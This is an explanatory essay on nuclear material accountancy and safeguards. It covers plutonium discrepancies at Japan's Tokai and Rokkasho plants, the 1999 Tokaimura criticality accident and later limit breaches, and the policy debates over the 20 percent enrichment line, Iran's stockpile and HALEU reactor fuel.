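The first was at a fuel plant that opened in 1988, where plutonium powder stuck to the insides of the gloveboxes. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the holdup without dismantling anything, but only with an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent, or just over 10 kg. Even if all 69 kg was stuck in the boxes, the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing, so it wanted the boxes cut open. The operator resisted until an American advocacy group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the matter public. The operator then shut the plant down, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced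 the MUF to below 10 kg.

Cochran and Paine used a hypothetical plant of this sort to show what a lower significant quantity would change. If 15 kg of material sticks in the plant each year and the operator can measure it to within 10 percent, the uncertainty takes about five years to approach 8 kg but passes 1 kg within the first year. The lower value would oblige inspectors to demand a clean-out four years sooner, though it would not make the measurements more accurate.

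The second problem was that decades of fuel work had left an estimated 100 to 150 kg of plutonium in scrap, much of it too impure to measure well from outside. Even in the best case, an average error of 10 percent, the uncertainty on 150 kg was 15 kg. By the 3.29 rule, somebody would have had to take about 49 kg before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing. In 1998 the operator agreed to a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform, so that inspectors could verify it more accurately.

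The largest figure came from the reprocessing plant. In January 2003 Japan announced that, since operations began in 1977, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel was supposed to contain. Within months it revised the unexplained part to 59 kg:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal fuel casings | 12 kg |
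| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know these amounts so exactly, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. Their doubt is reasonable, but the starting figure was also uncertain. Reactor operators calculate the plutonium in used fuel instead of weighing it. Ehinger and Johnson report that the calculations at Tokai had a different bias for each type of reactor, so part of the 206 kg may never have existed.

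None of this is evidence of theft, and the IAEA has never accused Japan of intending to divert material. Plants can also underestimate how much material is stuck in their equipment. At Cadarache in France, the operator of a closed fuel plant expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. Two weeks into the clean-up, workers had collected 22 kg, and the final total looked likely to reach 39 kg.

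### Cameras, seals and watching the process

Since the balance could not settle the question, the IAEA added evidence from containment (walls, locked vessels and seals that reveal tampering), surveillance (mostly cameras) and process monitoring, which tracks the level and density of liquid in the tanks to check that each transfer matches what the operator declared. Inspectors use these methods to look for signs that someone has moved plutonium, which is easier than proving that every kilogram is still there.

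Tokai was a poor place to start because safeguards had not been a priority when Japan built the plant, as Johnson and Ehinger (2010) recall in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*. They add that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough and that early retrofits were unusable or inadequate. In 1987 the IAEA drew up a 28-item improvement plan, which took about ten years to carry out. Researchers began studying near-real-time accountancy at Tokai in 1978, but inspectors did not use it until 1991.

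Safeguards planning for Rokkasho began much earlier in the plant's life. The operator started talks with the IAEA in 1988, when there was no plant of that size to use as a model, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved had always recognised that measurements alone were too insensitive to detect the loss of one significant quantity there. The IAEA and its partners therefore installed more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. Inspectors helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks. They planned to verify the plutonium in process about every ten days, and to visit and take samples at short notice.

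This gave inspectors far more to work with than they had at Tokai. The IAEA shared instruments with the Japanese authorities and the operator to save money and space, but then had to spend heavily to make sure that nobody could alter the data. Reviewing camera footage took so much time that Ehinger and Johnson recommend using fewer cameras. They call trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource.

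Kuperman and colleagues accept that seals and cameras help, but argue that they can't replace better accounting because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch. Neither side is neutral, since Johnson ran the Rokkasho project and Kuperman and colleagues oppose building more such plants. The critics have the stronger argument on one point, because nobody has published a probability that all this equipment would reveal a loss of 8 kg. That probability could be high, but a large number of cameras doesn't show that it meets the IAEA's goal of 90 to 95 percent.

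### Practice in 2026

Rokkasho has not yet started commercial operation. IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the operator expects to separate the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027. By fiscal 2030 it expects to process 400 tonnes of fuel a year, yielding 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. An error of 0.5 to 1 percent of that plutonium would be 16 to 32 kg, or two to four significant quantities. That is less than at full capacity, but still too much for the balance alone to meet the goal.

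Japan's accounts now show smaller discrepancies because its plants are nearly idle. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) states that the country separated no plutonium in 2025. The reprocessing plants recorded 3.2 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) as a decrease, against a stock of almost 3,800 kg, and the fuel fabrication plant recorded 0.5 kg as an increase. Both figures are well below the significant quantity of 8 kg, but 3.2 kg is three times the value the NRDC proposed, even in a year when the plants separated no plutonium.

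In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities. It based this on finding no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, so the conclusion covers the whole country and does not depend on each plant's books balancing to within 8 kg. Once the IAEA has drawn this conclusion about a state, it may reduce its accounting checks at some declared plants.

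One argument for shifting effort away from declared plants is that Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa all made material for weapons programmes in places that inspectors were not checking. Kuperman and colleagues object that relaxing checks at declared plants is safe only if the IAEA can find every hidden plant, and they question whether it can.

The significant quantities have not changed. Pellaud told the NRDC in 1994 that the IAEA was studying the implications of changing them, as part of a wider reform. A protocol followed in 1997 that gave inspectors more access but set no new quantities. Moore discusses a lower plutonium value only as a hypothetical, and mentions no proposal before the IAEA to adopt one.

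### A wrong limit and an unverifiable one

8 kg is probably too high an estimate of what a technically capable state would need. The IAEA's spokesman said so in 1994, and DOE uses half that amount. Governments could lower the number if they were willing to pay for the extra inspections. In the earlier example of a store with 200 cans of 1 kg each, inspectors measure 50 cans for a 90 percent chance of catching a loss of 8 kg. To have the same chance of catching a loss of 1 kg, they would have to measure 180 cans, which is tedious and expensive but feasible.

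Accounting at an 800-tonne reprocessing plant could not reliably detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium over a year, let alone 1 kg. Detecting 8 kg would require a measurement error of no more than 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of the plutonium passing through, and detecting 1 kg would require 0.004 percent. Cochran and Johnson describe an error of between 0.5 and 1 percent, which an IAEA vote to lower the significant quantity would not reduce.

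Raising the limit to 246 kg, which the instruments can measure, would make it verifiable, but that figure is unrelated to the amount a weapon needs. The remaining choices are better instruments, smaller plants, more reliance on seals and cameras, or no such plants. Kuperman and colleagues would build no more of these plants until safeguards can meet their stated goals. At a plant with Rokkasho's design capacity, cutting the significant quantity from 8 kg to 1 kg would lower the chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity through the yearly material balance from about 6 percent to about 5 percent.

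## Tokaimura in 1999 and breaches of criticality limits since

On 30 September 1999, three workers at Tokaimura, Japan, put seven batches of uranium into a tank that was limited to one batch, or 2.4 kg, at a time. The resulting criticality accident killed two of them. The limit was easy to check because the uranium came in batches of that size, whereas nobody can accurately check for a loss of 8 kg of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant.

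### The licensed process and the shortcuts

The plant belonged to JCO, a Sumitomo Metal Mining subsidiary, which converted uranium into forms used by fuel makers. Two large buildings could process 715 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. According to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999), a third, smaller building could process 3 tonnes a year at up to 20 percent, and typically ran for about two months a year. In September 1999 it was making a solution of 18.8 percent enriched uranium for Joyo, an experimental reactor.

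Under the licensed procedure, workers dissolved each batch of uranium powder in nitric acid in a dissolving tank. The solution then went into columns too narrow for a chain reaction, where nitrogen bubbles mixed it, and from there into bottles. A wide precipitation tank further along the line was for turning solution back into a solid, one batch at a time, and was not needed for this order.

JCO departed from the process in stages. Workers first dissolved the powder in 10-litre steel buckets, which saved about an hour. *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-Mura, Japan* (Richardson, 2000), which contains the findings of three American specialists, dates this change to 1986. *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), an article in the French atomic energy commission's magazine, *Clefs CEA*, dates it to 1993. In 1996 or 1997 the company wrote the buckets into its procedure without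 government permission. That procedure also let workers collect six or seven batches, about 15 kg of uranium, in the narrow columns.

Collecting so much solution in the columns broke the licence's mass limit, but their narrow shape kept it subcritical. In 1999 the workers used the precipitation tank instead. The tank had a stirrer and was easier to empty than the columns, whose drain tap was only about 10 cm above the floor, making it awkward to fill bottles. Without the protection of the narrow shape, only the mass limit remained, and the company's written procedure already disregarded it.

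Accounts differ on how much JCO's safety staff knew. Clefs CEA reports that they approved the first changes, but the NRC's review of the accident (2000) found that the manufacturing and quality divisions had approved the revised procedure without them. Company spokesmen told the press that JCO had not sent the procedure to the regulator because it knew the regulator would reject it. Before the final change, a supervisor asked a production engineer about it, and the engineer saw no need to consult the safety managers, whose advice was optional.

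### Seven batches in one tank

On 29 September the workers poured four batches into the tank through a funnel. The next morning they added two more and had nearly finished pouring the seventh when the solution went critical at about 10:35. The tank was 45 cm across. The American standard allows a pipe no more than 26.6 cm across if its shape alone is to prevent criticality, even for uranium enriched to 5 percent.

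The reported quantities are consistent with one another. Seven batches of 2.4 kg make 16.8 kg, and investigators recovered 183 grams from the last flask, which leaves 16.6 kg. *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from the Nuclear Safety Commission's official Japanese inquiry, gives the same total. At 18.8 percent enrichment, this uranium contained 3.12 kg of uranium-235. McLaughlin and colleagues give the volume as 45 litres, which fits the intended concentration of 370 grams of uranium per litre better than the 40 litres in early reports. They also found the quantity consistent with measured critical values, so nothing suggests that the limit was wrong.

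The tank had held four times the permitted mass overnight without going critical, and it did not go critical after the sixth batch either. Someone judging the limit by that experience would have concluded that it was far too strict.

Clefs CEA suggests another reason for the workers' confidence. They were used to uranium enriched to 5 percent, for which JCO's mass limit was 16 kg, and they carried that experience over to the new material:

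| | 5 percent enriched | 18.8 percent enriched |
|---|---|---|
| JCO's mass limit for uranium | 16 kg | 2.4 kg |
| Uranium-235 in that amount | 0.80 kg | 0.45 kg |
| Uranium-235 in 16.6 kg of uranium | 0.83 kg | 3.12 kg |

Seven batches of the workers' usual material would have only slightly exceeded the limit. Two of the three workers had never run this process, and the third had a few months' experience. JCO told the American visitors that it taught workers the mass limits but not the consequences of criticality. A worker who knows only the limit cannot tell that it depends on enrichment or that exceeding it could be fatal.

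### Stopping a twenty-hour reaction

Most chain reactions in solution soon shut themselves down, but at JCO a jacket of cooling water about 2.5 cm thick surrounded the lower half of the tank. It carried heat away and reflected neutrons back into the solution. Clefs CEA states that without this water, the 16.6 kg of uranium would not have gone critical.

The first burst produced at most about 3 percent of all the fissions. The rest came from a slow reaction that lasted nearly 20 hours. Computer modelling indicated that draining the jacket might stop it, and at a meeting late that evening the authorities decided to try.

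The pipes were just outside the building, where radiation limited each team to a short visit. From 02:35 on 1 October, teams of three took turns going in. Opening a valve released only a little water, so they broke the pipe, and the power fell to about a quarter of its previous level before levelling off. At about 06:15 they forced out the remaining water with argon gas, and the reaction stopped. Workers later added 17 litres of boric acid, a neutron absorber, which they had to fetch from a research institute because JCO had none.

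The doses to the three workers are in gray equivalent, a unit that adjusts for the greater harm done by neutrons:

| Position | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the funnel | 16 to 20 | Died after 82 days |
| Pouring the solution | 6 to 10 | Died after 210 days |
| At a desk a few metres away | 1 to 4.5 | Left hospital after almost three months |

The 24 employees who worked to stop the reaction received up to 48 millisieverts (4.8 rem), according to a later Japanese estimate, though some early dosimeter readings reached about 120. Tokaimura was also the first processing accident to give members of the public measurable doses. About 90 percent of the roughly 200 evacuated residents received less than 5 millisieverts, and none received more than 25.

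### What the regulator had ruled out

JCO's licence application included an analysis concluding that a criticality accident was not credible. Japan's Science and Technology Agency agreed, finding in its safety review "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures". The American visitors thought this conclusion must have relied heavily on workers following the rules. The Nuclear Safety Commission also found that the review had concentrated on equipment design and paid little attention to how people would operate the equipment.

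That finding also weakened the measures that might have limited an accident:

- JCO had no criticality alarm. Its gamma radiation alarms did sound, but it had no neutron monitors to show that the reaction was continuing. Neutron readings at the site boundary confirmed this only after 17:00.
- Japan's national plan for nuclear disasters left out plants of this kind. JCO took about 40 minutes to report the accident and did not tell the fire service that it was nuclear. The mayor recommended evacuating homes within 350 metres at about 15:00, without advice from the national government. The advice to some 310,000 people to stay indoors came at 22:30.
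- The regulator last formally inspected the plant in 1992. Officials on a newer patrol programme visited the building twice in 1998 and 1999, but it was not operating either time.

After a fire and explosion at another nuclear plant nearby in 1997, the regulator decided against inspecting JCO because the company had reported no incidents, according to the NRC. That record was weak evidence of safety, since a plant that hides its changes from the regulator will also report few incidents.

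Officials at a Japanese research institute asked the American visitors, "To what extent must one be prepared for workers not following any rules?" The visitors answered that workers need to understand why the rules matter. That answer is sensible but still makes safety depend on the workers. The Nuclear Safety Commission also recommended physical protection through limits on both mass and volume, and a tank too small to hold seven batches would have prevented this accident regardless of what the workers believed.

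The visitors also recommended that plants keep some emergency capability even where analysis suggests that an accident is not credible. That capability costs little compared with the damage if the analysis is wrong. JCO expected to pay at least $93 million in compensation to local people and businesses, and the government revoked the company's licence.

### A low-enriched accident

The uranium was enriched to 18.8 percent, which made it LEU. It contained 3.12 kg of uranium-235, about 4 percent of a significant quantity, and belonged in Category III, which requires the least guarding. Both classifications were correct, because the amount was of little use to a weapons programme or a thief.

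A bare metal sphere of 20 percent enriched uranium needs a mass of about 750 kg to go critical, but 16.6 kg of slightly less enriched uranium, dissolved in water, went critical in JCO's tank.

Raising the enrichment from 19.9 to 20.1 percent would barely change the danger of an accident, but it would move 3.12 kg of uranium-235 into Category II and make it count as an eighth of a significant quantity. Within the LEU range, JCO's own limit fell from 16 kg to 2.4 kg as enrichment rose. A plant that treated all LEU alike would therefore miss most of the change in danger to a worker beside the tank.

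### Columbia and Los Alamos

The NRC concluded in April 2000 that a similar accident was unlikely at American commercial plants and that its oversight needed no changes. In 2016 one of those plants, Westinghouse's low-enriched reactor fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, exceeded a criticality limit in a different way, when uranium built up in a scrubber that washes exhaust gases from the process. Staff cleaned out the scrubber that May, and in July Westinghouse told the NRC that the deposit had contained about 87 kg of uranium, against a limit of 29 kg.

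If that uranium was enriched to 5 percent, it contained about 4.4 kg of uranium-235, compared with the standard's limit of 1.64 kg for a solution at that enrichment. The uranium did not go critical, presumably because the deposit was drier or less compact than the solution for which the limit was set. Workers at JCO had knowingly carried each batch to the tank, but at Columbia, as at Novosibirsk, the uranium collected where the plant had expected very little. Stricter control of batches would therefore not have prevented the buildup at Columbia.

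In August 2011 technicians at the Los Alamos laboratory broke spacing rules by placing eight rods of plutonium metal close together to photograph them, according to a 2017 report by the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation. In June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused most work in its plutonium building because of problems with criticality safety, and some operations stayed shut for years.

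Specialists call a breach of this kind an infraction. An infraction often uses up only part of the safety margin, as when a single batch is accidentally doubled, so the number of infractions is a poor measure of how close a plant came to an accident. The number can also rise because staff get better at noticing and reporting them. Infractions are still useful warnings, especially when the same one keeps happening, because each harmless breach can make the limit look unnecessary.

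### The record since 1999

In October 2020, the NCSD Education Committee still listed the JCO accident as the most recent criticality accident reported at a processing plant worldwide. The last one in the United States was in Idaho in 1978.

Twenty-one years without an accident is encouraging, but the strength of the statistical evidence for an improvement since 1999 depends on which earlier years are used for comparison. Processing plants had six accidents from 1966 to 1999. At that rate, the next 21 years would have had three or four, and the chance of none would have been about 1 in 40. But only two of the six happened after 1978. At that lower rate, the chance of none is about 1 in 7, so the accident-free period could easily be luck.

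The NCSD Education Committee credits better standards, hazard analysis, equipment design and oversight, along with more formal working methods and the sharing of lessons. These explanations are reasonable, but they come from specialists assessing their own profession, and the committee does not consider whether plants were processing less material. American and Soviet plants, most of them making material for weapons, had 20 of the 21 accidents before JCO. Both countries sharply reduced their production of weapons material around the end of the Cold War.

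Narrower vessels probably explain much of the drop in accidents after 1965, but smaller quantities of solution processed may explain more of the record since 1999. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare accidents with the amount of enriched uranium and plutonium solution processed each year, which the committee does not report.

Processing less material does not necessarily make each operation safer. The JCO building had less than half a percent of the site's capacity. The company had last made this solution about three years earlier and had since laid off around a third of its workforce, so nobody with much experience of the process was left.

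## Two disputes over the 20 percent line since 2010, Iran and new reactor fuel

The uranium in the JCO accident was enriched to 18.8 percent, just under the 20 percent line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Many research reactors use fuel enriched to 19.75 percent. The line dates from a 1954 American export rule. For decades few people disputed where it was set, because the uranium just below it was used mostly in research reactors, in small amounts.

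Two disputes have tested the 20 percent line since 2010. Iran began enriching uranium to almost 20 percent that year and to 60 percent in 2021. Reactor companies, many of them American, now want tonnes of fuel enriched to just under 20 percent.

### Why most of the enrichment work comes early

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, illustrated the process with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms leaves seven in 140, or 5 percent, which is typical of power station fuel. Removing another 105 leaves seven in 35, or 20 percent. Removing only 27 more leaves seven in eight, or 87.5 percent, close to the 90 percent or more that weapon designers prefer.

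This is a simplification, because some uranium-235 ends up in the plant's waste and the effort is not simply proportional to the number of atoms removed. Engineers measure the effort as separative work. For each kilogram of product, it depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste, whatever technology the plant uses. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer from May 2026, and Iran Watch's *Iran Moves Closer to a Bomb*, written early in the dispute, give these shares of the work needed to turn natural uranium into weapon-grade uranium:

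| Enrichment reached | Share of the work already done | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 70 percent | Iran Watch |
| 5 percent | 71 percent | Holdren |
| 19.75 percent | 90 percent | Iran Watch |
| 60 percent | 97 percent | Holdren |

The first two figures are closer together than they should be, presumably because the estimates assume different amounts of uranium-235 left in the waste. Estimates of the last step also differ, but both are small. By Holdren's figures, about 3 percent of the work remains after uranium reaches 60 percent enrichment. Rob Goldston, in a Times of Israel blog, puts the remaining work at about 1 percent of the work already done.

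A country that stops at 20 percent has therefore done about nine-tenths of the work, and one that makes only power station fuel has done most of it. If officials had wanted the line to show how much work remained, they would have put it far lower.

For the same reason, a limit on enrichment does little by itself to restrain a country that has its own enrichment plants. The size of the stock also matters, because a large stock of low-enriched uranium represents a great deal of enrichment work already done.

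### Iran's 20 percent uranium and the 2015 limits

Around 2010, Iran had more than two tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. Its research reactor in Tehran needed fuel enriched to almost 20 percent, and Iran Watch expected the reactor to run out of fuel within a year or two. Iran began enriching uranium to that level itself, citing the reactor's needs.

Uranium at 19.75 percent is still low-enriched by the IAEA's definition. Inspectors therefore put Iran's new product in the same class as power station fuel, with a significant quantity of 75 kg of uranium-235 and a year to detect a diversion. Other governments took it much more seriously. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, reported that Iran stopped making 20 percent uranium under an interim deal reached in 2013. Iran diluted part of its stock to 5 percent or less and set the rest aside for reactor fuel.

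The full agreement of 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent, far below the 20 percent line, and from keeping more than 300 kg of the product. The 300 kg limit applied to the weight of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, including 7.4 kg of uranium-235, which is about a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium.

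These paired limits resemble Lawrence Hafstad's 1954 proposal, which capped a country's holding of 20 percent uranium at an amount containing 6.2 kg of uranium-235. The two amounts are probably close by chance. Hafstad allowed any quantity of uranium enriched below 10 percent, which made sense when the customers could not enrich it further themselves. Because Iran could, its 3.67 percent uranium needed a cap too.

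International law did not make the limits permanent. The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The resolution's own provisions were to end in October 2025, ten years after the agreement's adoption.

The agreement broke down well before then. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later exceeded both limits. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* dates the first stockpiling of uranium enriched to 60 percent to April 2021. Two months earlier, Iran had stopped applying the protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

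Sixty percent is three times the level that defines highly enriched uranium. But passing 20 percent did not in itself break Iran's safeguards agreement, which allows enrichment to any level if the material is declared and stays in peaceful use. The 3.67 percent limit came from the 2015 deal, which had little force by then.

### The stockpile in significant quantities

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, estimates what Iran had in the form of hexafluoride on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The last two columns here follow from its figures. They are maximums, because the IAEA gives only the upper end of each range of enrichment:

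| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kg. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters*, one significant quantity at this enrichment is 41.7 kg, because that amount contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

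Uranium enriched to 60 percent makes up less than 5 percent of Iran's enriched uranium by weight, but Goldston calculates that it accounts for about half of the separative work used to produce the whole stock.

Because the material in the third row of the table falls below the 20 percent line, the IAEA divides its uranium-235 content by 75 kg, which gives half a significant quantity. If the same material counted as highly enriched, the IAEA would divide by 25 kg and get about one and a half.

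Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that the 60 percent stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added that this doesn't mean Iran has a bomb (*UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Associated Press story in Castanet, November 2025). He seems to have divided the stock by the significant quantity. If so, his estimate depends on a planning figure that critics have called too high since 1994, and a lower figure would give more than ten bombs.

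Holdren and the Institute for Science and International Security both write that a state could use 60 percent uranium in a weapon without enriching it further, and the IAEA classes it as direct-use material. Weapon designers prefer 90 percent but don't require it. News reports usually describe Iran's stock as "near weapons-grade", which wrongly suggests that Iran would still have to reach 90 percent.

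### War and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Even this finding was not based on Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent.

Israel attacked the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

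Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on steps to resume inspections, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. Later that month the UN reimposed sanctions at the request of European governments, a few weeks before resolution 2231 was due to end. The IAEA now reports on Iran under the older Security Council resolutions, which require it to suspend all enrichment. On that reading, Iran's legal enrichment limit has fallen from 3.67 percent to zero. In November 2025 the IAEA board asked for a full account of the stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

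In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency asked to check the inventory there. Iran answered that the complex had come under illegal attack and repeated its refusal. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a second round of strikes.

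An interim deal between Washington and Tehran seemed likely to reopen the sites to inspectors. Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (24 June 2026) reported that Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment plants, but that Tehran said visits would happen only after a final deal. The two sides reached no final deal, and in September the board reported Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

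The IAEA's next report, dated 13 November 2026, repeated the figure of 440.9 kg because the agency had no newer figure. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that inspectors could not locate the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium either. In 2026 Iran had let inspectors into its Bushehr power station, which uses Russian fuel, but not into the enrichment plants. In late November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, quoted in JNS's *Iran*, said that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the strikes.

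None of this shows that Iran has diverted the uranium. Iranian officials have said the country no longer enriches, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Grossi said in October 2026 he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). But the IAEA's goal is to detect the diversion of such material within a month, and by November it had gone 17 months without being able to check.

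Moving the line would not help with this problem. Inspectors can precisely measure the enrichment and weight of uranium when they have the cylinder in front of them, but they don't know where the cylinders in Iran are.

### Reactor fuel by the tonne

The second dispute concerns high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), here meaning uranium enriched to between 10 and just under 20 percent. Existing power stations use fuel enriched to about 3 to 5 percent. Many new designs need more, often because a small reactor core loses a large share of its neutrons through its surface. Most designers favour 19.75 percent, because extra uranium-235 makes nearly every part of the design easier but fuel at 20 percent or above counts as HEU.

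Kemp and colleagues, including Edwin Lyman, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel, argued in *Science* in June 2024 that the practical limit for weapons is below 20 percent enrichment. Using an approximate calculation from unclassified data, they put it at about 12 percent. They accept that at about 6 percent, where a fast chain reaction first becomes possible, the mass needed for a weapon would be prohibitive.

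They recommended keeping power reactor fuel below a ceiling of 10 to 12 percent enrichment or, if companies continued to use higher enrichments, moving the larger quantities from Category II to Category I protection.

Their case depends as much on quantity as on enrichment. The research reactor designs in Hafstad's memorandum used between 7 and 29 kg of 20 percent uranium. The American government is helping to pay for more than ten reactor concepts, including TerraPower's Natrium, with cores of several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. A core of 1,000 kg would be 32 times the limit Hafstad would have set for a whole country's holdings at 20 percent.

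A single power reactor could hold 1,000 kg on one site, which undermines an older judgement by regulators. They had thought it implausible that thieves would rob many research reactors at once, and collecting 1,000 kg in lots of 29 kg would have meant robbing 35 of them.

The other judgement is about states. The IAEA allows a year to detect the diversion of low-enriched uranium because it assumes that a state would have to enrich the uranium further before using it in a weapon. If a state could use the fuel directly in a weapon, a year would be much too long.

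Kemp and colleagues went further and wrote that countries with such fuel "would be only days away from a bomb". That claim is hard to defend because the IAEA's conversion time is one to three weeks even for highly enriched uranium in a chemical compound, and HALEU fuel would presumably take at least as long.

### Objections to a lower ceiling

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, first criticize the calculation. They argue that Kemp and colleagues applied a rule of thumb developed for highly enriched material to a material that behaves differently, without showing that the rule still holds. They point out that the same method would make even 6 percent uranium look usable, although Kemp and colleagues rule that out as impractical.

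This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 12 percent, but it doesn't show that 19.75 percent uranium is safe, and Cosgrove and Read don't claim that it is. They write that without classified information, nobody can quantify how difficult it would be to make such a weapon.

They also reread J. Carson Mark's 1984 testimony to Congress, on which Kemp and colleagues rely. Mark said it was "possible on paper to imagine" an explosion at 10 percent, but he called the penalties "quite tremendous". He warned against "blind black and white categorisation" and was willing to consider 50 percent fuel for research reactors. His testimony therefore supports the claim that 20 percent is not a physical barrier, but gives little support for replacing it with a barrier at 10 percent.

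Cosgrove and Read's third objection is about cost. Kemp and colleagues wrote that many reactors could go ahead under the lower ceiling with "only modest economic consequences". Their source was a set of workshop papers on microreactors, which produce roughly 1 to 10 megawatts of electricity, and the finding there doesn't carry over to other designs. According to Cosgrove and Read, the effects would vary widely:

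| Type of reactor | Effect of a 10 to 12 percent ceiling |
|---|---|
| Larger reactors with fuel made of tiny coated spheres | Should still work |
| Smaller reactors with the same fuel | Not viable |
| Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons | Impossible with uranium alone, so they would need plutonium |

Their strongest point is in the last row. If the ceiling led designers of fast reactors to choose plutonium, more weapons-usable material could end up in civilian hands. To avoid this, governments would have to restrict plutonium fuel at the same time. Kemp and colleagues do not discuss the possibility.

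The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, objected mainly to the United States acting alone. In an open letter to *Science*, it argued that governments had agreed on the existing definitions through the IAEA and should make any change the same way. An American limit that other suppliers ignored might achieve little. But the 20 percent line began as a unilateral American export rule, and international endorsement came 26 years later.

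The society also noted that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. That record is reassuring about research reactors, but they used small quantities, so it is little evidence about cores of a tonne or more. The letter also states that Kemp and colleagues call any uranium with a finite critical mass weapons-usable. That is wrong, because they set the practical limit at about twice the enrichment at which a fast chain reaction becomes possible.

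Holdren's 2026 explainer takes another position, that a uranium explosive becomes theoretically possible at about 20 percent enrichment but is hardly practical even at that level. The theoretical limit is well below 20 percent, but his judgement about practicality is close to that of the IAEA's advisers. The public literature is not enough to determine who is right.

### The National Academies study

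Everyone in this argument wanted an assessment from people with access to the classified work. Kemp and colleagues asked Congress to order a study by the weapons laboratories, with an independent review and an unclassified summary. Cosgrove and Read thought a study was reasonable, but objected that Kemp and colleagues had already said it should lead to a lower limit. The American Nuclear Society made the same objection and deferred to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

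Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, replied in January 2025 that the agency was "finalizing plans to commission a National Academies report" (Hruby 2025, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*). The National Academies advise the American government on science. She listed enrichment, quantity, fuel form and reactor type as the factors that matter, a broader test than a single percentage.

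The study was only a plan, announced less than three weeks before a change of government. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, which von Hippel helped to found, doubted whether Hruby's successor would be as open to the question, but reported that people still expected the study to go ahead. Even a finished study might not end the public argument because, according to Hruby, the agency's reports on the subject are largely classified.

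Meanwhile, the government was funding the supply of this fuel. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), an August report from Congress's audit office, lists $1.8 billion in awards to two companies to build HALEU capacity. It found that demand estimates vary and that supply may fall short in the near term. In March 2026 the NNSA brought 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed Japanese research facility to the United States for use in new reactors. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) calls this the largest single international shipment of uranium by the agency's material management office.

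These purchases make a lower ceiling harder to adopt each year, because a company that has designed its core around 19.75 percent fuel can't simply switch to 12 percent. Kemp and colleagues gave this as a reason for urgency, saying that companies need to know the risks before they settle on a design.

### A sharp line across a gradual change

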